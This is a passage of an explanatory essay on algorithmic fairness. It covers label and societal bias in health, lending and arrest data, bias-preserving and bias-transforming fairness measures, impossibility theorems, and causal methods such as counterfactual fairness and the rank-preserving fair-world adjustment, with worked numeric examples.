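Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that other manufacturers would make similar changes. In a later interview, the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer said many of the algorithms used for this purpose still had the bias. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) describes a 2024 review of 30 studies, which linked AI use to worse racial disparities in health care. It also gives the example of a scheduling algorithm that used factors such as employment and past missed appointments, and Black patients waited 33 percent longer than others.

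Insurers face a problem closer to the bank's. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and Djiberou Mahamadou (2026) warn that AI tools could reinforce "historically unjust denial patterns".

A 2024 federal rule prohibits healthcare providers and certain others from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. A court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but the health department confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that its other provisions remain in force. However, KFF reports that the Trump administration has reduced or eliminated equity requirements for AI in health care and is challenging state laws that require strict bias audits.

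### Arrests as a record of crime

Arrest records can contain label bias and societal bias at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 people in one neighborhood and 150 of 1,000 in another commit a certain offense. Police catch 40 percent of the offenders in the first neighborhood and 60 percent in the second, where they patrol more. They make 40 arrests in one and 90 in the other, so the recorded rate is 2.25 times as high in the second neighborhood. This is the product of two ratios:

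150/100 × 60%/40% = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

Unequal policing accounts for one factor of 1.5. Suresh and Guttag treat it as measurement bias because the same crime leads to arrest more often in heavily policed communities. Perfect records of who committed the offense would remove this factor but not the other factor of 1.5, which reflects a real difference in offending.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that if we could measure crime perfectly, the data would be free of statistical bias but not of societal bias, because crime rates reflect social conditions and how the law defines crime. If lawmakers ban conduct common in one group but allow equally harmful conduct common in another, the two groups' crime rates will differ even under perfect policing.

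Developers can try to reduce the effect of unequal policing by predicting only violent arrests, where it seems to matter less. This makes the label a better record of crime, but the record will still reflect any violence caused by poverty or poor schooling.

A court might reply that it needs to know how dangerous a defendant is, whatever the cause, because a victim suffers either way. This is a good reason to want accurate predictions, but it does not show that the difference in crime rates is just or that detention is the right response to it.

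### Three spaces and two worldviews

Developers have to assume something about how their records relate to the people recorded. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) formalizes these assumptions mathematically. It describes a decision process using three "spaces", each a set of points with a distance between every pair.

The construct space represents people by the qualities a decision should depend on. Two people are close in this space if they are alike for the purposes of the task. The observed space represents the same people by what the records contain. The decision space contains the possible outcomes, such as "approve" and "refuse". A college might want to admit applicants partly for their grit, meaning perseverance toward a goal. Grit belongs to the construct space, but the college can only observe something like a questionnaire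 score.

On this account, a decision process is fair if people who are close in the construct space receive similar decisions. But nobody can observe that space directly, so any guarantee of fairness needs an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews.

"What you see is what you get" holds that the records preserve the real differences between people. For every two people p and q,

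|d(p, q) − d̂(p̂, q̂)| ≤ ε,

where d is the distance between them in the construct space, d̂ is the distance between their records p̂ and q̂, and ε is a small number such as 0.01. The prejudiced loan officers violated this condition. A man and a woman who would both repay are at distance 0 in ability to repay, but if the officers approved him and refused her, their labels are at distance 1.

"We're all equal" holds that groups look nearly the same in the construct space, though individuals within them may differ. For every two groups Xᵢ and Xⱼ,

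W(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) < ε.

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which the members of one group would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. For a yes-or-no construct, W is the difference between the groups' base rates. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women would repay, W is 0. If only 300 of the women would, W is 0.2.

Which assumption holds in the loan examples depends on the construct:

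| Situation | Construct | "What you see is what you get" | "We're all equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers refuse 200 women who would repay | Ability to repay now | False | True |
| Employers underpay women; labels are accurate | Ability to repay now | True | False |
| Employers underpay women; labels are accurate | Ability to repay if pay had been fair | False | True |

The last two rows describe the same applicants and records. Changing the construct turns a societal bias into a label bias, because labels that correctly record who can repay now are wrong about who could have repaid under fair pay. Ekstrand and colleagues make the same shift when they discuss redlining. They call it a societal bias, which accurate records would preserve. But when they describe it in terms of spaces, they take the construct to be an innate ability to build wealth, so the racial gap appears only in the observations.

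The choice has practical consequences, because each worldview supports different fairness measures.

### Why the data cannot decide

In both loan examples, the share of applicants with a positive label is 50 percent for men and 30 percent for women. We can divide any such gap into two parts:

recorded gap = gap in the construct + gap added by the records.

Under "what you see is what you get", unfair measurement adds nothing to the gap, and under "we're all equal", there is no real difference between the groups. The records show only the total gap. If it is 20 points, all of it could come from unfair measurement, as at the prejudiced bank, or all of it could be real, as at the bank whose applicants had suffered pay discrimination. It could also be 10 points of each, in which case both worldviews are false. Friedler and colleagues allow for this possibility, since unfair measurement may widen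 a difference that already exists.

Knowing more about how the variables relate may not help. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, explain that many causal models can produce the same data. In their example, a country records each visa applicant's country of origin, religion, work and application result. Without further assumptions, data from a system in which religion affects the result could look identical to data from one in which it does not.

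Researchers can sometimes learn more by running an experiment. Kusner and Loftus suggest showing healthcare professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. If the recommendations differ, the name influenced them. But most aspects of ethnicity are harder to vary than a name, so such experiments may underestimate discrimination.

A better measurement of the construct can also help, as health records did in the study of the cost algorithm, but it brings its own assumption. The count of chronic conditions relied on diagnoses, so if doctors miss more illness among Black patients, the real difference in health was larger than the count showed. Laboratory results strengthened the finding because they depend less on a doctor's judgment.

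No measurement can settle whether a lender should care about applicants' ability to repay now or the ability they would have if they were paid fairly. Two people could agree on every fact about the applicants and their employers and still disagree about that.

### Is "we're all equal" a fact or a moral claim?

Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both a factual and a moral reading, since the mathematics is the same. On the factual reading, the groups do not differ innately in the relevant abilities. On the moral reading, the groups may differ, but the decision should treat them as if they did not, because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of a neighborhood school.

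The two readings need different support, however. Evidence could count against the factual claim, but how much it has to show depends on the construct being measured. "No innate differences" is a much weaker claim than "no differences now". Someone can believe that men and women are born equally capable of managing money and still accept that, after years of unequal pay, fewer women in a certain group can repay a loan. Equality at birth is therefore not enough to make the axiom true for a bank that wants to know who can repay today.

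That evidence doesn't refute the moral claim, but the claim still needs a defense. Friedler and colleagues draw on John Roemer, who argues that people should not suffer for the circumstances of their birth or for bad luck but should answer for their own effort and choices. On this view, whether to assume that groups are equal depends largely on when society should stop making up for unequal opportunities. A college that sees admission as a chance to make up for unequal schooling might assume that the groups are equal. An employer choosing a surgeon has more reason to judge applicants by their current skills, even if some had worse opportunities to acquire them.

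The readings also differ in what happens after the decision. If men and women are equally able to repay, a bank that corrects its labels can lend to more women without expecting women to default more often than men. If they are equal only in the moral sense, some of the additional borrowers will default, and someone has to bear the loss. Refusing them loans avoids that loss but leaves them to bear the consequences of their employers' discrimination.

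## Which fairness measures accept the labels, and which contain an ideal?

An auditor who suspects that a bank's loan officers were sexist should avoid any fairness measure that their decisions would automatically pass. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, calls such measures "bias preserving". A measure is bias preserving if a classifier that copies its labels perfectly, so that Ŷ = Y for everyone, satisfies it no matter what the labels are. The paper calls every other measure "bias transforming", because meeting it can require departing from the labels.

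### Applying the test

Equalized odds is bias preserving. If Ŷ = Y, the classifier approves everyone whose label is 1 and nobody whose label is 0, so for every group a

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = 1 and P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) = 0.

Neither value depends on the group, so the true positive rates are equal and so are the false positive rates.

The proof for calibration is similar. Treat the perfect copy as a score R that is always 0 or 1. Then

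P(Y = 1 | R = 1, A = a) = 1 and P(Y = 1 | R = 0, A = a) = 0,

and the same score again means the same thing in every group.

Demographic parity is different, because a perfect copy approves each group at its base rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | A = a).

The copy therefore fails whenever base rates differ. If the officers approved 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the copy will approve the same percentages.

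Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 measures from a 2018 review and classified 13 as bias preserving. The table lists the main measures of each kind.

| Measure | What it requires | Does a perfect copy of the labels always pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Equal true positive and false positive rates | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | Yes |
| Calibration | The same score means the same rate of positive labels | Yes |
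| Overall accuracy equality | Equal shares of correct predictions | Yes |
| Fairness through unawareness | No direct use of the protected attribute | Yes, if the copy can do without that attribute |
| Demographic parity | Equal rates of positive predictions | No |
| Conditional demographic parity | Equal rates among people alike in a chosen respect | No |
| Fairness through awareness | Similar predictions for similar people | No |
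| Counterfactual fairness | The same prediction if the person had belonged to another group | No |

Two of the 13 measures are bias preserving only under the condition shown for fairness through unawareness. This condition is often easy to meet, because other features can reveal a person's group, as surnames did at St George's.

The test doesn't show whether a measure is good or bad. An auditor may want to preserve labels that come from blood tests for diabetes, for example. "Bias transforming" covers every measure that isn't bias preserving, which would include a rule that the bank must refuse all men. Wachter and colleagues argue that the aims of EU discrimination law favor bias-transforming measures, but they accept that these can also do harm.

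The two kinds of measure also differ in what an auditor needs to know. An auditor can check demographic parity from the bank's decisions alone. Checking equalized odds also requires labels showing who would repay, and the bank gets none for the people it refuses. Approving some applicants at random would often be the only way to find out whether a system in use satisfies equalized odds.

### Why the impossibility theorems leave out the perfect classifier

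Calibration and equalized odds are both bias preserving, though the dispute over COMPAS made them look like opposites. A program that predicted every rearrest correctly would have satisfied both, even if police arrested Black offenders more often than white ones.

The theorems about this conflict make an exception for such a program. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved the conflict for risk scores. *The Impossibility of "Fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) extended the result to many other measures of yes-or-no predictions.

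The exception exists because these measures differ only in how they distribute errors, and a perfect classifier makes none. Wachter and colleagues therefore treat the choice among bias-preserving measures as an engineering decision about how to balance errors. This understates how much the choice matters to a defendant kept in jail by mistake, but they are right that all of these measures take the labels as correct.

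If base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds moves further from demographic parity as it matches the labels more closely. The gap in approval rates is (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates, so approval rates can be equal only when TPR = FPR, meaning the bank is as likely to approve a defaulter as a repayer.

### Equal rates among whom?

The ideal in demographic parity is that equal shares of each group should receive the decision. Conditional demographic parity requires this only among people who are alike in some chosen respect, S:

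P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, S = s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, S = s), for every value s.

If S is salary, men and women with high salaries must have the same approval rate, and so must men and women with low salaries. The overall rates can still differ, as in this example:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High salary | 600 | 200 |
| Approved, at 70% | 420 | 140 |
| Low salary | 400 | 800 |
| Approved, at 20% | 80 | 160 |
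| All approvals | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |

The bank satisfies conditional parity when S is salary. But if employers paid these women less than men for the same work, conditioning on salary treats the result of discrimination as a good reason to refuse them. If S is instead job and experience, and the men and women are alike in both, conditional parity requires equal approval rates overall, which the bank does not have.

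We can't determine from the table which variable to use. We have to decide which differences between people may properly affect whether they get a loan, and that is a moral question. Wachter and colleagues warn that developers may deliberately choose a variable that makes their system look good. They want developers to publish the choice, along with summary statistics, so that regulators and the people affected can challenge it.

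S can also be the label, Y, which turns the formula into equalized odds. An auditor who uses equalized odds has therefore also chosen how people must be alike. Wachter and colleagues object to making this choice without defending it.

Measures that compare individuals involve the same kind of choice. Fairness through awareness requires a college to treat similar applicants similarly, but someone has to define "similar". *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a college that concludes adversity lowered one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. The college could then count an applicant from that group who scored 1500 as similar to an applicant from another group who scored 1600.

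### Which measure stops a gap from growing?

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, connect the choice of measure to the two worldviews: "we're all equal", on which groups do not differ in the construct, and "what you see is what you get", on which the labels match it. They say that a model amplifies disparity if its predictions differ between groups by more than the construct does. With Y* for the construct, this means

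|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)| > |P(Y* = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y* = 1 | A = 1)|.

They look for a measure that rules out amplification without also ruling out a model that predicts the construct perfectly.

If "we're all equal" is true, the real gap between groups is zero, so any difference in approval rates counts as amplification. Demographic parity is then the right measure, and a perfect predictor of the construct satisfies it. If "what you see is what you get" is true, equalized odds is enough, because it limits the gap in approval rates to (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates, which can't exceed the real gap.

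Using equalized odds under the wrong worldview can hide amplification. The classifier at the prejudiced bank satisfied equalized odds against the officers' decisions, but its approval rates differed by 16 points when they should have been equal.

Demographic parity never permits amplification, but it reduces accuracy when groups really differ. Yeom and Tschantz prove that if two groups' base rates differ by d, a model with demographic parity can have an accuracy of at most 1 − d/2, averaged over the groups. At the bank whose applicants included underpaid women, 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women could repay, so the limit is 90 percent. The bank could reach that limit by approving the 500 men who would repay, the 300 women who would, and 200 women who would not. It would be right about every man but only 80 percent of the women.

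A third measure, predictive parity, does much worse at preventing amplification. It requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in each group, and refused applicants to have been equally likely to repay. This is calibration applied to yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the same bank approves 990 of the 1,000 men and only 10 of the 1,000 women, and 497 of these men and 5 of these women repay, about 50 percent of each group. Among those refused, 3 of the 10 men and 295 of the 990 women would have repaid, about 30 percent of each group. Apart from rounding, the bank satisfies predictive parity, although its approval rates for men and women differ by 98 points and the shares who would repay differ by only 20.

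Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is often true in practice, so they also allow for cases in between. If half of a 20-point gap in the labels is real, approval rates may differ by up to 10 points. Someone has to estimate the real fraction from other evidence, because it can't be determined from the labels.

A model that passes Yeom and Tschantz's criterion can still be unfair in other ways. For example, it could approve equal shares of two groups while being right about everyone in one and wrong about everyone in the other. They offer the criterion as a way to show that a model is unfair, but not necessarily that it is fair.

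### When is demographic parity morally justified?

On this account, any real difference in the construct can justify a difference in approvals. The underpaid women are less able to repay, so the bank can approve fewer of them without amplifying a disparity. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) considers whether it matters how such a difference arose.

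"On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity" distinguishes people's abilities from the potential they were born with. It uses the term "life's bias" for circumstances, such as better schools or richer parents, that lead groups with the same potential to develop different abilities. Life's bias need not be unjust. On some views, parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and raises test scores. Extra medical care for a group prone to a genetic disease is also a form of life's bias, and it may make society fairer.

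This suggests using demographic parity if and only if the groups were born with equal potential and the difference in the data comes from mismeasurement or injustice. Hertweck and colleagues consider this rule the natural moral extension of "we're all equal", but reject it because of two counterexamples.

In the first case, the rule requires parity, but parity would be wrong. Suppose all children have the same inborn risk of a painful disorder that shortens their lives, but pollution during pregnancy raises the risk. Because of discrimination, mothers in the "green" group are poorer and more often live near chemical factories, so more of their children develop the disorder. A treatment before birth cures it but gives the child a migraine about once a month. A perfect predictor would select green children for treatment at a higher rate than "orange" children. To equalize the rates, doctors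 would have to leave a sick child untreated or give a healthy child migraines. Neither would make anyone better off, and nobody has reason to complain about the perfect predictor.

In the second case, fairness seems to require parity even though the rule does not. A flood hits a crowded city, where most orange people live, and its suburbs, where most green people live. A system sends rescue drones wherever they will save the most lives. It therefore concentrates on the city, and orange people are ten times as likely as green people to be rescued. The groups live apart only because each slightly prefers its own company, so no injustice caused the difference. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal need for rescue, so the groups should have equal prospects. They would balance this equality against the number of lives saved rather than enforce it fully.

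The first counterexample is more convincing, as they acknowledge. In the flood, anyone in the suburbs seems to have the same complaint, whatever their group. Rescuers could equalize the group rates by sending extra drones to green families there and ignoring their orange neighbors, but that would hardly be fairer.

In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) respond to the disorder case by also considering whether a decision benefits the person who receives it. A job interview benefits any qualified applicant, so interviewing groups at equal rates may be fair. But a treatment with severe side effects benefits only someone who has the disease, and a loan benefits only someone who can repay it. Wachter and colleagues likewise warn that blindly enforcing demographic parity in lending could bankrupt more people in disadvantaged groups.

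### Violent crime and careless selection

Men commit more violent crime than women, which is why Hellström and colleagues doubted that anyone would want equal arrest rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a court must decide whom to detain before trial. If released, 100 of 1,000 men and 20 of 1,000 women would commit a violent crime. A perfect predictor would select those 120 people. If the court had to detain equal numbers of men and women, 60 of each, it would at best release 40 men who would commit a violent crime and detain 40 women who would not.

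Men might be less violent in a better world, if upbringing and social expectations cause some of the difference between men and women. Courts in that world would detain fewer men because fewer men would be dangerous. Jailing harmless women today would match that world's equal detention rates without making anyone less violent.

Physical strength raises a similar problem. Yeom and Tschantz observe that requiring demographic parity between men and women could make a model of strength too inaccurate to be useful. If 90 percent of men and 10 percent of women could lift a certain weight, their theorem would limit the model's accuracy to 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

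Demographic parity also does not restrict whom a classifier chooses within each group. Binns recounts the objection that a classifier can satisfy it by picking members of one group at random to "make up the numbers". The bank could approve the 500 men who would repay and choose 500 of the 1,000 women by lottery, making both approval rates 50 percent. Since 300 of the women would repay, the lottery would on average approve 150 of them and refuse the other 150, while approving 350 women who would default.

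The lottery would also hurt women's chances of getting loans later. The bank's new records would show women defaulting on 70 percent of their loans and men on none, and a classifier trained on those records would learn to rate women as worse risks. Equalized odds, measured against ability to repay, would reveal the problem immediately, because the true positive rate would be 100 percent for men and 50 percent for women.

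### The case for respecting actual base rates

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that even an all-knowing predictor would violate demographic parity when base rates differ, and presumably that would not make it unfair. Hedden also uses an example with equal base rates to argue against most of the other measures.

Each person gets a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the marked chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50 percent. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as marked.

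| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins and their chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positives | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False positives | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The algorithm violates demographic parity and equalized odds, but it seems perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms and bases its predictions on the only relevant fact. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a chance of heads closer to 50 percent, which makes them harder to predict. Hedden considers eleven criteria and concludes that ten are not necessary for fairness, though violating one of them may still be evidence of unfairness. The exception is calibration, in the strict form that requires scores to equal actual rates.

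Unlike the rooms in Hedden's example, race and sex can affect both how people behave and the features a model is given, and they have been grounds for oppression. Hedden grants this but replies that one fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. Di Bello and Gong, quoted in Stewart's *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), answer that the same violation may be fair when scores match the true risks and unfair when they don't. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions the special status of calibration, arguing that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of it entails unfair bias.

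The coin example also assumes there is no label bias, since every coin has the correct chance written on it. A bank or hospital has only its records. As the diabetes study showed, a score can be calibrated to doctors' diagnoses and still understate the risk for Black patients. Hedden's argument supports calibration to actual outcomes, which an auditor often can't measure.

Benjamin Eva proposed another measure in 2022, called base rate tracking. As Stewart formulates it, the average score must differ from the base rate by the same amount in every group:

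E(R | A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = E(R | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 1),

where E(R | A = 0) is the average score in group 0. Rearranging the terms gives

gap in average scores = gap in base rates.

Demographic parity, applied to average scores, would require a gap of zero. Base rate tracking requires whatever gap is in the labels.

According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva considers base rate tracking necessary for fairness and weak calibration insufficient. Suppose the bank that approved 990 men and 10 women gave everyone it approved a score of 0.9 and everyone it refused a score of 0.1. People with the same score repay about equally often in both groups, so the scores satisfy weak calibration. But the average score is about 0.89 for men and 0.11 for women, and base rate tracking rules out this 78-point gap because the base rates differ by only 20 points.

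*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) also closely connects base rate tracking to the idea that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. But *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that the measure has its own conflict with equalized odds. For yes-or-no predictions, equalized odds makes the gap in approval rates equal to (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates, while base rate tracking requires the two gaps to be equal. If base rates differ, both can hold only when TPR − FPR = 1, which again means a perfect classifier.

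Bias-preserving measures also contain an ideal. Stewart identifies it by supposing that a measure holds for every possible way of dividing people into groups. Equalized odds then requires everyone with the same outcome to get the same score, while base rate tracking and strict calibration require every prediction to be correct. Stewart finds it hard to object to this ideal, the standard one might expect "on a biblical judgment day".

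A judge on that day would presumably know who could have repaid, but the bank knows only what its records show. At the prejudiced bank, base rate tracking would require men's average score to be 20 points higher than women's, because the officers refused 200 women who would have repaid. At the bank whose applicants included underpaid women, the 20-point gap is real, and a score that reflects it gives the bank correct information. The objection to that score has to be moral, such as the argument in *Affirmative Algorithms* (Zhang, 2022) that equal accuracy is not enough for equal justice.

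## How can an ideal world be specified precisely?

Nobody has records of how many of a bank's women applicants would repay if employers had paid them fairly. To estimate the number, the bank needs a model of what causes what. It can then remove the unfair pay from the model and calculate what would change.

### A causal graph of loan applicants

Such a model usually starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The bank's applicants might fit this one:

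- sex → field of study → repayment
- sex → income → repayment
- age → income, and age → repayment

Here women tend to study different subjects from men, and employers pay them less. Sex affects whether a person repays only through field of study and income. The descendants of sex are the variables we can reach from it by following arrows. These are field of study, income and repayment, but not age.

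Equations then describe how large each effect is. Leaving age aside, suppose a man's income is $45,000 + U and a woman's is $35,000 + U, where U covers everything else that affects income and varies in the same way among men and women. What would a woman who earns $40,000 earn if she were a man? *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) answers such questions with a three-step method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first step is to infer U from her sex and income, which gives $5,000. The second is to change her sex in the equations but keep her U. The third is to recalculate her income, which comes to $50,000.

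A causal model can reveal discrimination that a simple comparison of rates would miss. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) imagine an employer whose applicants are half men and half women, where 99 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women have a criminal conviction.

| | Hired, with a conviction | Hired, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |
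| Everyone | 5.95% | 5.15% |

A conviction greatly lowers the chance of being hired for both men and women. The overall rates in the bottom row make convictions seem hardly to matter because the employer prefers men and nearly everyone with a conviction is a man. If convictions were distributed at random, the employer would hire 3.5 percent of people with one and 12.5 percent of the rest.

### Counterfactual fairness

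Kusner and colleagues call a prediction counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one as a member of another group. Write Ŷ(a′) for the prediction a person would get if the protected attribute were a′, with U unchanged and all the attribute's descendants adjusted to match. Counterfactual fairness requires that

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a),

where X is the person's other features and the equation holds for every prediction y and every group a′. The woman who earns $40,000 must therefore get the prediction she would get as a man earning $50,000. A classifier that looks only at income will usually break this rule.

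A perfect predictor of repayment will too, if sex affects repayment. Even if default is the ideal thing for a lender to measure, Kusner and colleagues do not want the lender to base its decisions on it when circumstances outside their control have made members of one group more likely to default.

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute. In the loan graph, that leaves the bank with only age to predict from. The alternative is to estimate U and predict from that. Kusner and colleagues tried this with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex had influenced all of these. One of their models therefore predicted each student's score and earlier grades from race and sex, and kept only the residuals,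 the parts that race and sex did not predict. Another inferred a hidden variable, "knowledge", that was independent of race and sex.

| Model | Typical error in predicted grade |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Residuals only | 0.918 |
| Hidden "knowledge" only | 0.929 |

The fair models lost a little accuracy, though the test measured accuracy against grades that the researchers themselves considered biased.

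Deleting the protected attribute can make a fair prediction unfair. In another of their examples, aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge members of that race. If it knows each driver's race, it can work out how well a red car predicts aggressive driving for that driver.

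Counterfactual fairness is closely related to demographic parity. If U is distributed the same way among men and women, predictions based on U will be too, so approval rates will be equal. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. The two can differ, at least without such a change. For example, the bank that chose women by lottery had equal approval rates, but a woman with good prospects would have had a better chance as a man.

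### Removing only the unjust paths

Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, rules out every influence of sex on a prediction. Nabi and Shpitser think some influences are acceptable. In their example, sex could affect hiring at a construction firm directly, through the number of children an applicant has, or through a test of physical strength. They consider the direct influence and the one through children unjust, but the strength test reasonable because the job requires strength. The same test might be discriminatory for an accounting job.

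They measure discrimination by a path-specific effect, which is the change in the outcome when sex changes along some paths but stays the same along the others. In the loan graph, the bank could treat an applicant as a man when it calculates her income and as a woman when it considers her field of study. It would then treat a history graduate who earns $40,000 as one who earns $50,000.

Their fair world is the probability distribution closest to the real one in which the unjust effect is absent or small. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) gives a compact formula for it. With the limits on the unjust effect written out, the fair distribution p* is

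p* = the q that minimizes D(p ‖ q), subject to ε₁ ≤ unjust effect under q ≤ ε₂.

Here p is the real distribution and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The limits ε₁ and ε₂ set how much discrimination is tolerable. In practice, a developer fits a model to the data in the usual way but rejects any version whose unjust effect falls outside the limits.

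New applicants are hard to assess with a fair-world model because their data come from the real world. A woman's actual income already reflects unfair pay, so the bank can't just enter it into the model. Nabi and Shpitser instead ignore the affected variables and average over the values those variables might have had in the fair world. This discards information about her, which they think is unavoidable because using all of it would be discriminatory. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) tries to overcome some of the method's limitations.

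Nabi and Shpitser tested the method on the COMPAS data, treating the direct path from race to reoffending as unjust and the path through prior convictions as fair. In an unrestricted model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Restricting this multiplier to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent, while removing race from the model lowered it to 64.0 percent. In census data on income, they treated both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unjust. Removing those effects lowered accuracy from 82 to 72 percent.

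The same mathematics can represent affirmative action. A college can require race to have at least a certain positive effect on admission along paths it chooses, instead of holding the effect near zero.

### A world where sex and race have no effect

*What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) starts from Aristotle's principle that justice means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. People are never equal in every respect, so someone has to decide which respects matter for the task. Bothmann and colleagues call a person's measure on those respects their worthiness, w. A treatment t is fair if t = s(w), where the rule s applies to everyone and never reverses the order of worthiness. For a loan, w might be the applicant's probability of repaying.

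Suppose being a woman lowers that probability because employers pay women less, and society decides that women should not bear the consequences. The relevant probability is then the one a woman would have in a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, where protected attributes have no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. In the loan graph, the FiND world has no arrows from sex to field of study or income.

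To define counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues imagine the same world but change a female applicant's sex. Bothmann and colleagues instead keep her sex the same and imagine a world in which it makes no difference to repayment. They then train and test the classifier on an approximation of data from that world.

They remove every path because they believe many current laws forbid treating people differently on the basis of a protected attribute, whatever route its influence takes. They accept that these norms may change. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) note that the framework also has an adjusted version, which keeps effects that society considers acceptable.

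If every path from gender to the outcome is removed, men and women have the same base rate. Leininger and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on the FiND world's data would then satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once. Equal base rates and perfect prediction are the two exceptions to the impossibility theorems. Removing every path also makes "we're all equal" true by construction, even if men and women differ in the real records.

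### The rank-preserving method, step by step

Nobody has data from a FiND world, so developers have to construct such data from real data. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) does this by keeping each person's rank within their own group. A woman who earns more than 70 percent of women of her age gets the income of a man who earns more than 70 percent of men of that age.

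Suppose she is 30 and earns $40,000. With invented figures, the calculation goes like this:

1. Train one model to predict women's income from age and another to predict men's. For a 30-year-old, they predict $34,000 and $44,000.
2. Subtract the prediction for women from her actual income. Her residual is $6,000.
3. Rank her residual among those of all the women. It is at the 70th percentile.
4. Find the residual at the 70th percentile among men, which is $8,000.
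5. Add this to the prediction for a 30-year-old man. Her income in the fair world is $44,000 + $8,000 = $52,000.

With residuals, the bank doesn't need a separate income distribution for every age, but it has to assume that incomes spread around the prediction in much the same way at every age.

The bank repeats the procedure for field of study. If it records only whether someone studied engineering, there are no ordinary percentiles, so the method uses predicted probabilities instead. In the training data, the bank also adjusts the women's repayment labels, using their new incomes and fields. It leaves the men's data unchanged. The bank then trains a classifier on the adjusted data, without including sex as an input.

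When the woman applies for a loan, the bank adjusts her features and gives them to this classifier. Suppose her field stays the same, and for a 30-year-old in that field the probability of repayment is

20% + 1 percentage point for every $1,000 of income.

A loan applicant earns $40,000. Her predicted chance of repaying is 60 percent based on that income and 72 percent based on the income she would have in a fair world. A bank that approves everyone above 70 percent would lend to her if it used the fair-world figure, but her chance of repaying a loan today would still be 60 percent because she still earns $40,000.

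### Does the method work?

Bothmann and colleagues tested the method on simulated loan applicants, for whom they could generate both a real world and a fair one. In the simulated real world, sex affected loan size, savings and credit risk. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time with 10,000 people for training and 1,000 for testing.

On average, the predicted chance of being a good credit risk differed between men and women by 11.2 percentage points in the real world and by 0.2 points after the adjustment. The ranking of individuals also came close to their ranking in the simulated fair world, with a correlation of 0.89. An older method, fairadapt, also nearly eliminated the difference between men and women but recovered individual ranks less well, with a correlation of 0.81.

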